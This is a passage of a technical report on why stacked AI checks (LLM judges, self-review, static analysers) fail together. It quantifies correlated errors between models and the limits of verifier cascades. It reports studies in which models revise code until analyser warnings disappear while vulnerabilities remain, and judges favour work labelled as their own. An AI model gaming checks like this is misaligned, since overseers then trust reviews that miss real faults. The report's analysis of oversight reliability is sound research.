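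*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates how such chains would perform if the checks' verdicts were independent. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds by four. If 55% of the initial answers are right, fewer than one in 1,000 of those that pass five such checks will be wrong.

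This requires the verdicts to be independent when we know only that the answer is wrong, and not what is wrong with it. Verdicts that are independent for each particular fault still fail this requirement whenever some faults are harder to notice than others. Aksu warns that checks which reread the same evidence add little, but leaves open how partly correlated chains behave.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, answered it with a simple model. Each wrong answer has its own probability θ of passing a check, and θ varies from answer to answer. For a given answer, successive verdicts are independent and all have the same θ. At first, Han also assumes that right answers always pass. If a share p₀ of answers is right before checking, the share that is right among those that pass k checks is

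p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × E[θᵏ])

For two checks, E[θᵏ] is Eckhardt and Lee's E[θ²]. Han compares this formula with independence for a check that passes 30% of wrong answers on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. Half of the answers are right to begin with:

| Checks | Wrong answers among those that pass | The same, if verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|
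| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 13% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

Han proves that each check adds less evidence than the one before it unless θ is the same for every wrong answer. An accurate measurement of the first check therefore doesn't show how much less the later checks in a chain will add.

The rate of decline depends on how many wrong answers have θ close to 1. If θ can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals 1, the share of wrong answers that pass all k checks eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is larger when nearly undetectable errors are rarer. In the table b is about 1.6, so doubling the length of an already long chain cuts the remaining errors to about a third, which a single extra check would achieve if the checks failed independently.

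Errors that always pass put a ceiling on reliability. If they are a share s of all wrong answers, no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × s)

With p₀ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the ceiling is 91%.

These results are theorems about the model. Han chose the values behind the figures in the table and tested the estimation methods only on simulated data. In those simulations, two verdicts on each wrong answer were enough to estimate the correlation roughly, but the ceiling was much harder to estimate. With five verdicts per answer, the methods could barely distinguish a case where 10% of errors always pass from one where those errors pass 97% of the time, even though the ceilings are 91% and 100%. Fifty verdicts per answer were enough to distinguish the two cases. Such measurements also have to use the answering model's own errors, since a verifier may be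 good at spotting other errors and still miss these.

Assuming a single θ for each answer suits repeated runs of one verifier. With checks of different kinds, each answer would need a separate θ for each kind, as in the 1989 model.

### One objection is enough

Checks that can each block the work behave like a 1-out-of-2 system rather than a majority vote, so adding a check can never increase the number of missed faults. It can increase the number of false alarms, because faultless work has to pass one more check.

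Doctors face the same choice when they treat a patient as possibly ill if either of two tests is positive. Let mA and mB be the probabilities that each test misses an illness, and fA and fB the probabilities that each gives a false alarm. The standard formulas, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a disease of sheep, amount to

P(both miss) = mA × mB + covariance of the misses

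P(at least one false alarm) = fA + fB − fA × fB − covariance of the false alarms

Positive dependence therefore increases misses and reduces false alarms. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both effects with a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers and gave false alarms for 9.9% of the patients without cancer. If the results had been independent, two tests would have found 99% of cancers, with false alarms for 19% of patients without cancer. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and false alarms rose only to 13.6%. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but the false-alarm rates are based on 1,299 patients.

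In Dong's experiment, the auditor blocked about 4.5% of correct programs after one reading and 16% after eight. Eight independent readings would have blocked about 31%. Because the readings were dependent, they produced roughly half the detections and half the false alarms that independence predicts. Pooling 20 readings by three models raised detection to 48%, but 36% of correct programs were flagged in at least one reading.

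False objections recur because some correct work looks wrong. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), LLM reviewers that had rejected a correct program rejected it again in 139 of 167 cases. Asking the same model to reconsider will therefore remove few false alarms, and a second rejection is weak evidence that the first was right.

False alarms also make up a larger share of objections when faults are rare. The same paper estimates that if 10% of programs are faulty, at least a third of rejections would be of correct code, compared with about an eighth if 30% are faulty. Each successful check leaves fewer faults for the next one to find, so later objections deserve more suspicion. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found this pattern when a language model did a second round of review. In one version of the procedure, the share of errors found rose from 53% to 62%,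 but the share of reported errors that were real fell from 30% to 17%.

### When more checks make accepted work worse

Extra checks can also lower the quality of what passes, if they reject right answers faster than wrong ones. Take the earlier example, in which nine wrong answers in ten pass a check with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.9. Suppose that each right answer passes with probability 0.8, and that half of all answers are right to begin with:

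| Checks | Right answers that pass all | Wrong answers that pass all | Right answers among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 82% |
| 2 | 64% | 9% | 88% |
| 3 | 51% | 7.4% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.5% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 49% |

After two checks, 90% of the surviving wrong answers are of the kind that is more likely to pass than a right answer, so a third check does more harm than good. Han proves in general that another check helps only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. A check that is good on average meets this condition at first but may not later. In Han's own example, a check passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass peaks at 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty.

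Under Han's formula, false rejections affect quality even if the system keeps generating new answers until one passes, although Han suggests that they only add time in this case. The answer that passes still comes from the same mixture of right and wrong answers that survive the check.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) provides a small example of this. It describes a system that writes olympiad proofs and checks them with variants of one language model, Nemotron. Two variants judged each proof eight times each, and the panel accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favorable. In a sample of 300 proofs, selected to include many difficult ones, the panel accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones. Of the 25 proofs it accepted, 23 were correct. Adding eight judgments by a third variant would have removed two of the correct proofs but neither of the two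 incorrect ones. One of the incorrect proofs had only a minor formal gap, but the other used an invalid argument to support an answer that a counterexample refutes, and it received full marks in all 24 judgments.

The panel did worse under a relaxed rule that required only 14 approvals out of 16. It rejected 59% of correct proofs but accepted 17% of incorrect ones. The designers kept the strict rule because a rejected proof stayed available for improvement and could still become the final submission, whereas accepting a wrong one ended the search.

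## How often language models miss the same errors

When one language model gets something wrong, other models are more likely than usual to get it wrong too. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found this in models that answered exam questions, graded other models' work and searched documents for planted errors. The published figures vary widely, mostly because researchers used different statistics. For example, one study reports a 16% overlap between the errors of leading models, and another 87% agreement on the same wrong answer.

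### Four statistics from one table

Suppose that two models each examine 100 programs. Every program contains one fault, which belongs to one of four types, and a model is right if it names the type. In this invented example, each model is wrong about 20 programs:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

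On six of the 10 programs that both models get wrong, they name the same wrong type. Researchers could describe this result in four ways:

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Result if the models erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a wrong answer | 6 / 10 | 60% | 33% |
| Overlap of the error sets | 10 / (10 + 10 + 10) | 33% | 11% |
| Correlation of errors, φ | (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) | 0.375 | 0 |
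| Effective number of votes | 2 / (1 + 0.375) | 1.45 | 2 |

Agreement on a wrong answer is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap of the error sets, or Jaccard index, is the number of items both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. The correlation, φ, is the covariance of the two models' error scores, rescaled to be 1 when they err on exactly the same items and 0 when they err independently. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of k correlated ones. It equals k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between pairs.

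An assessor who wants to know how often two checks will both fail needs the correlation and the two error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the relationship as

P(both wrong) = pA × pB + φ × √(pA(1 − pA)) × √(pB(1 − pB))

where pA and pB are the error rates. In the example this is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. It is the covariance formula for two known programs, with the covariance split into a correlation and a part that depends only on accuracy.

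The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong can't replace the correlation in this formula, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. If a check can only pass or fail a piece of work, two checks that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong verdict. The overlap between two models' errors is also hard to interpret without their error rates. An overlap of 33% indicates strong dependence if each model is wrong 20% of the time, but independent models that are each wrong half the time would have the same overlap.

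### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

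More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only two points. Perhaps weak models make scattered mistakes, while strong ones err mainly on questions with one tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because all the models that gave the right answer would be marked wrong for the same response.

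In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found even more agreement. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Flaws in the test caused some of the joint failures. Of the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models had not received, and one contained an inconsistent answer option.

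Random choice is a weak standard of comparison because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a stricter one in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with three recent language models that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four graded work that people had already graded. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, although Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to produce different errors.

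To see how much of this came from general habits, such as grading too harshly, they calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other work with the same criterion and the same correct grade. That happened only 50% of the time. A second model of Jev's type gave similar results, at 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's confident errors about as often as the cheaper ones did.

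These figures are for a selection of errors that were especially likely to recur. Across all of Jev's errors on the tasks graded on a scale, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on work graded by several people, 62 were on items the graders disagreed about.

Identical wrong answers matter most when a vote picks the most common answer. If one objection is enough to stop faulty work, a fault gets through only when every check misses it, whether or not the checks give the same wrong answer.

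### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli repeated the test with a second collection of sentences and with a task that offers two possible explanations for an event:

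| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-model vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Second set of sentences | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

At an average correlation of 0.39, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, however many models vote. The formula concerns the precision of an average, so a nine-model vote need not be exactly as accurate as a vote between two independent models. Unanimity was still less reassuring than it looked, because on the first task all nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9% of those labels were wrong.

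For checks that can each block a piece of work, a better measure is how often all nine models were wrong, which was on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). The models' average error rate was 32%, so two independent models would both have been wrong on about 10.5% of items, and three on about 3.4%. By this measure too, the nine models were equivalent to between two and three independent ones.

Kohli then sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, to estimate how much of the dependence came from difficult items. If the models had been independent within each group, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty between the groups accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups.

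This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because an item can be easy for people and hard for nearly every model. For example, the models used the label "contradiction" too readily, which accounted for about half of their wrong labels on the items that all nine got wrong. This shared bias suggests that similar training contributed to the dependence.

Correlations can be much higher when researchers measure the size of an error instead of marking answers right or wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasting errors would be correlated even if every forecaster judged the evidence perfectly, because they would all have given a low probability to any unlikely event that happened. The 0.77 for forecasts is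 therefore not directly comparable with the 0.39 for right and wrong labels.

### What an overlap of 16% means

Peng and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They had models judge whether long pieces of AI-written research and coding work met specific requirements. The error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. They concluded that errors depended more on each model's tendencies than on the difficulty of the requirement. On coding work, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

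However, accurate models have few errors to share. These three had average error rates of roughly 7% on research and 13% on coding. If "overlap" means the Jaccard index, independent models with those error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, and the reported overlaps correspond to correlations of about 0.22 and 0.24. These estimates are this report's, not Peng and colleagues', and they are rough because the published accuracy scores give equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied requirements. If "overlap" means the share of one model's errors that another also makes, the reported figures are still about 2.2 and 1.6 times what independence would produce. The three models' errors therefore seem to have been correlated, but less so than those of Kohli's nine.

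Combining both kinds of error may also hide some of the judges' tendency to accept the same bad work, which matters most because only that error lets a fault through. A strict judge errs mostly by rejecting good work and a permissive one by accepting bad work, so their errors rarely coincide. Two permissive judges could regularly miss the same faults while their low overlap with a strict third judge kept the average low.

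The measured overlap between two reviewers also depends on whether researchers count the errors they find or the errors they miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of 150 planted errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviews found 35 of the same errors and missed 65 of the same errors. The overlap is 41% for errors found (35 of the 85 that at least one review found) but 57% for errors missed (65 of the 115 that at least one review missed). The correlation is 0.31 either way. The 65 errors that both reviews missed are 43% of the total, compared with the 36% expected if the two models had missed errors independently.

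### The same model again, or a different one

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports how strongly errors were correlated on a set of hard questions. The correlation was 0.80 between separate answers by one model and 0.42 between answers by different models of similar accuracy. The first figure reflects the variance of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across questions for one model. The second reflects the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, which measures whether the same questions are difficult for both models.

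If every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, these correlations imply that when a model's first answer is wrong, a second answer from the same model is wrong 84% of the time and an answer from a different model is wrong 54% of the time. Both figures are far above 20%, but the different model would be right about three times as often on questions the first model got wrong.

Language models can have trouble with the same questions even if they aren't closely related. In the numerical estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected, errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among models from different families.

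Using a different model changes a review more than starting a new conversation, in which the reviewer can't see how the author produced the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 28% of the planted errors per review when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation, and 27% in a new one. In the new conversation, 32% of its findings were real, compared with 26% in the same conversation, but its overall score didn't improve significantly. GPT-5.4 found 40% of the planted errors with the same instructions that Opus had in the new conversation.

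The overlap between findings shows a similar pattern:

| Pair of reviews | Overlap of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude in its original conversation and in a new one | 60% |
| Claude in two new conversations | 52% |
| Claude in a new conversation and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude in a new conversation and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

The overlap with Gemini 2.5 Flash is low partly because that model found fewer errors. The advantage of changing models is also hard to separate from GPT-5.4's greater skill as a reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors, while one review by each model found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The matching program may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compared key words with descriptions in Korean, and in one set of reviews Claude had written 20 of its 30 descriptions in English.

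Choosing a model from another family reduces the correlation but does not always reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on false claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They read the models' judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of truth or falsehood in a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

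The benefit was small partly because some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average. The models were also wrong so often, on roughly a fifth of false claims, that many joint errors would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. The correlation matters more for more accurate models. If two models were each wrong 1% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, chance alone would account for less than 3% of their joint errors. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would prevent more than a quarter of them.

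To compare the studies, we converted their results into the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is wrong. If errors were independent, the last two columns would be equal. The conversions are our own calculations, and the rows for Chen assume an error rate of 20%.

| Source and task | Second model | Chance of error on any item | Chance of error when the first model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
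| Peng and colleagues, research | Different | 7% | 28% |
| Peng and colleagues, coding | Different | 13% | 34% |
| Chen, hard questions | Different | 20% | 54% |
| Chen, hard questions | Same | 20% | 84% |
| Kohli, first set of sentences | Different | 32% | 59% |
| *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted errors | Different | 57% | 69% |

The largest proportional increase in error rate among pairs of different models, a factor of four on research, comes from the study that seemed to contradict the others. This is partly because an error rate of 7% can rise fourteenfold, while one of 57% can't double.

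### Errors that every model makes

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a larger group will fail together. Suppose that three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and that any two are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs but underestimated shared failures by more as the groups grew. A small set of problems that nearly every model fails (θ close to 1) would produce this pattern, because adding models makes a shared failure less likely on the other problems but does little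 on these. On 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five.

Models failed together more often when they had no answers to choose from. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model failed on ten of the same questions. Options let a model recognise or guess an answer that it could not have produced. A reviewer looking for an unknown fault has no options to choose from, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide to code review. However, five language models graded the open-ended answers, and these graders may have shared errors of their own.

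Mistakes in the answer key can also make every model appear to fail. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own questions for this and flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so most of the shared error was real.

### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Someone who checks new work doesn't have an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error, and the checker can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

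The method gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, but it can miss many of them. If both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, the method can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that are right. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the minimum that contradictions alone could prove was only 2% to 11%.

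Models that answer consistently are the hardest to test this way. A model that misreads a specification the same way each time will accept the wrong program and reject the right one, and another model with the same misreading will give the same verdicts.

### When a model checks its own work

When a model reviews its own work, its errors as author determine which faults there are to find, so the review is not simply a second check. Suppose that a model misses 90% of misread requirements and 10% of arithmetic slips. If another author's faults are evenly divided between the two, the model misses half of them. If 80% of its own faults are misread requirements, it misses 74% of its own faults, although no individual fault is harder to find. In the formulas for checks, authorship changes the weight of each fault in the average but leaves θ unchanged.

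Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and calculated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating answers until a verifier accepted one. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Models better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

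Some of these models had already checked their answers while writing them. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models. Each model had therefore already missed its remaining errors in one check, so a second check by the same model would probably find few of them.

Grading models against another model's answers has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grading model. Wrong answers were marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

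A particular fault can also be harder for a model to notice in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. The models could evidently recognise most of these errors but did not check for them. A request for a review prompts the model to check, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 found about as many errors in its original conversation as in a new one.

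Telling a reviewer who wrote the work can also affect its judgement. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose sets of ideas for a story and then score the selections out of seven. When the judges were not told who had made a selection, they showed no general preference for their own, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. But a selection scored about 0.4 points higher on average when the instructions attributed it to the judge than when they attributed it to another model, whether or not the attribution was true.

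All ten judges gave higher scores to work described as their own. Stories have no correct answers, so this experiment can't show that such labels make reviewers miss faults. But a developer can remove the labels' influence simply by not telling the reviewer who wrote the work.

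## What deterministic analysers add to model reviewers

A deterministic analyser that finds few faults can still be a valuable second check if the language model reviewing the same code would miss those faults. Analysers and models tend to miss different kinds of fault. But much of this advantage disappears if a model writes the analyser's rules, judges its warnings or revises the code until the warnings stop.

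### How the tools find faults

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces and reports mismatches, such as adding a number to a date. Static analysers look for likely faults without running the program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used Semgrep and Bandit, which both match patterns in code. Semgrep's written rules resemble the code they search for, while Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs security tests on it. More elaborate tools, such as CodeQL, trace data through a program, for example from a web form to a database query.

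Differential testing runs programs instead of reading them. Back-to-back testing compares the outputs of two versions of a program, and differential testing extends this comparison to any programs that should behave identically.

An analyser is sound for a class of faults if it never misses one, and complete if every fault it reports is real. (Usage varies, and *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean not missing vulnerabilities.) If an analyser that checks for divisions by zero can't determine whether a divisor is ever zero, it must warn to be sound but must not warn to be complete. For most questions about what programs do when they run, no analyser can be sound and complete and always finish.

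Soundness covers only the stated class of faults, so a type checker that catches every type error can still pass a wrong formula. Many popular tools aren't sound even for the faults they target. *Infrared* (2022) describes all the bug finders it compares, including Facebook's Infer, as unsound. An analyser designed to be sound may still contain mistakes. *Csmith testing* (2012) describes how Frama-C's developers looked for such mistakes by comparing the values their analyser predicted for random C programs with the values the programs produced.

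### A check that misses always or never

With fixed rules and settings, an analyser either always finds a given fault or never does, so a second run adds nothing. Let b be the share of faults that the analyser misses. Let m be the model's miss rate over all faults, and m_b its miss rate on the faults that the analyser misses. Then

P(both miss) = b × m_b

Covariance = b × (m_b − m)

The covariance is negative if the model does better than usual on the faults that the analyser misses.

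Suppose a model always finds the same 70% of faults and always misses the other 30%. Analyser X finds only 10% of faults, but the model misses all of them. Analyser Y finds 40%, but the model finds all of those too. Adding X cuts the missed faults from 30% to 20%, while adding Y leaves them at 30%. Someone who multiplied the miss rates would expect 27% with X and 18% with Y, and would choose Y.

The number of faults an analyser finds still limits its value. One that finds 5% of faults can lower the share missed by at most five percentage points, however much its methods differ from the model's.

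Language models can be nearly as consistent as analysers from run to run. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran Snyk Code, their own company's analyser, and five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. The analyser reported the same 44 vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) every time. In 134 of the 158 cases where a Claude configuration found one of these, it found it in all five runs. The 161 Claude findings that were not on the analyser's list were much less consistent, and 80 of them appeared in only one run.

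### What analysers and models each miss

An analyser applies its rules to every line without tiring, but it can find only what the rules describe. A model can judge what code is for, but it may stop after finding one example of a repeated fault. If these are their main weaknesses, faults that are hard for one should often be easy for the other. The results by type of vulnerability partly support this:

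| Type of vulnerability | Share of Snyk Code's findings that each Claude configuration also found |
|---|---|
| Command injection, SQL injection and passwords written in code | 100% |
| Path traversal, which exposes files outside the permitted folder | 50–53% |
| Missing limits on the use of resources | 8–48% |
| Inadequate cleaning of input | 0–20% |

In the largest application, one configuration missed every path traversal fault in all five runs. The scoring was also lenient, because a model got credit for naming the right type of vulnerability even if it pointed to the wrong line.

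In all 25 runs on one application, the models also reported an SQL injection fault that the analyser had missed. Such a fault lets an attacker alter a database query, and Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real. But in all 25 runs on another application, the models wrongly reported SQL injection in a function that only printed the query. Unanimous agreement between runs therefore did not show whether a report was right.

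These results can't show whether the covariance is negative, because the analyser's own findings served as the answer key, so it could not miss any of them. A proper test needs a list of faults compiled without either check, and analysers have often done badly on such lists. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Semgrep, with free rule sets, found none of the known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins, while a method based on language models found three of the four. An analyser that misses every fault on the list has zero covariance with any model and catches none that the model misses.

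Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs that worked but failed security tests. On one set of tasks, the two tools together flagged only 4% to 6% of these programs, since many of the weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code. On another set, chosen because analysers flag typical solutions, the tools caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but 39% to 52% of all the working programs they flagged were safe.

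*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three analysers with three language models on 63 vulnerabilities in small C# projects. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a check finds most faults and gives few false alarms. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.80, and the analysers between 0.26 and 0.55. These scores rank the checks individually, but we can't tell from them which analyser would add most to a model, because that depends on how much the faults they find overlap.

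Analysers can overlap little in the bugs they find. According to *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022), Habib and Pradel found that three Java analysers, SpotBugs, Infer and Error Prone, mostly found different bugs but missed the large majority. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) cites a study in which three analysers located only 4.5% of bugs. Little overlap is weak evidence of diversity when tools find so few bugs, because two tools that each found 2% of bugs independently would both find only one bug in 2,500. But Semgrep and Bandit share rules for several common patterns, and in Lunghi and colleagues' results the proportions of programs they flagged tended to rise and fall together.

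The record of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, seems to favour AI models. Its developers run strict compilers, five static analysers and a tool that feeds the program random inputs, and they fix every problem these report. In 2025, two outside researchers sent them lists of further suspected faults found by AI-powered analysers. Curl's lead developer wrote in a weekly email that the lists contained 809 issues, about 15% of which were real problems that the team fixed (Stenberg, 2025).

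Finding some of these faults required an understanding of the code's purpose. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg describes code that broke the rules of the telnet protocol by failing to double a special byte. But he says that most were ordinary slips, such as mixed-up variables and small memory leaks, much like those that older analysers report. He suggests that the AI tool found so many largely because it could read all the source code, whereas the older tools could examine only the parts included in a particular build. The comparison also favours the AI tools because the developers had already fixed everything the older tools had found, so the older tools had, by construction, missed every fault that remained.

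### How dependence returns

An analyser and a model are two different checks only if the model has not influenced the analyser, its input or how its output is used.

A developer can ask a model to write rules for an analyser, which then applies them identically every time. But a model that doesn't recognise a type of fault is unlikely to write a rule for it, and will probably also miss it when reviewing the code. The same applies to test cases and to the annotations an analyser checks code against. For example, if a model wrongly labels a price in cents as a price in dollars, the type checker will accept every calculation that repeats the mistake. In Salako and Strigini's terms, the model's error is a common influence on the analyser and the model's review, so their misses are dependent even for a known fault.

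If a model sorts an analyser's warnings, it can wrongly dismiss a true one and let the fault through. An analyser that finds 40% of faults contributes at most 36% if the model dismisses one true warning in ten. If the model dismisses the warnings about exactly those faults it would have missed in its own review, the analyser contributes nothing.

Experiments suggest that false reassurance from an analyser misleads models more than false warnings do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to check, along with analyser notes, some of them falsified. Notes that falsely said a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and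 found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Liu and Gao reduced the harm by having the model verify each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes were false. In tests with false reassurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model improved less, and its gain was not statistically significant. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model finish its own review before it sees the analyser's output.

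Some faults escape both the analyser and the model reviewer even when the two don't communicate. If a shop's program gives a discount to the wrong customers, no general rule marks the code as faulty. A model can detect the mistake only if it has information about who should get the discount. The telnet fault in curl was different, because a public standard sets out the correct behaviour.

Dependence also returns when the model that writes the code learns to satisfy the analyser. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method that gives a model the analyser's warnings and has it revise the program until they stop. A language model judged whether the results were secure, agreeing with each of two human experts about 73% of the time. For programs by Qwen2.5-72B that still worked, Semgrep's warnings had these effects:

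| Working programs | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by Semgrep or Bandit | 23% | 88% |
| Judged secure | 42% | 54% |
| Insecure programs that the analysers flag | 81% | at most 25% |

These percentages come from dividing the published rates by the share of programs that worked, which fell from 83% to 55%. The revisions made the programs that still worked somewhat safer, but they removed warnings much faster than vulnerabilities. The analysers could not detect most of the insecure programs that remained, so running the same analysers again as a final check would have added little.

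Models sometimes follow an analyser even when it is wrong. In another set of tasks, the specification required a server to accept connections from other machines, and Semgrep flagged this as a risk. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the warnings.

### Compilers as a worked case

C compilers are an unusually good test of diversity because many teams have written one to the same standard. A tester can generate a random program, compile it with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did this with a generator called Csmith, which avoids constructs that the C standard leaves undefined or lets compilers handle differently. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they never saw two unrelated compilers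 produce the same wrong output.

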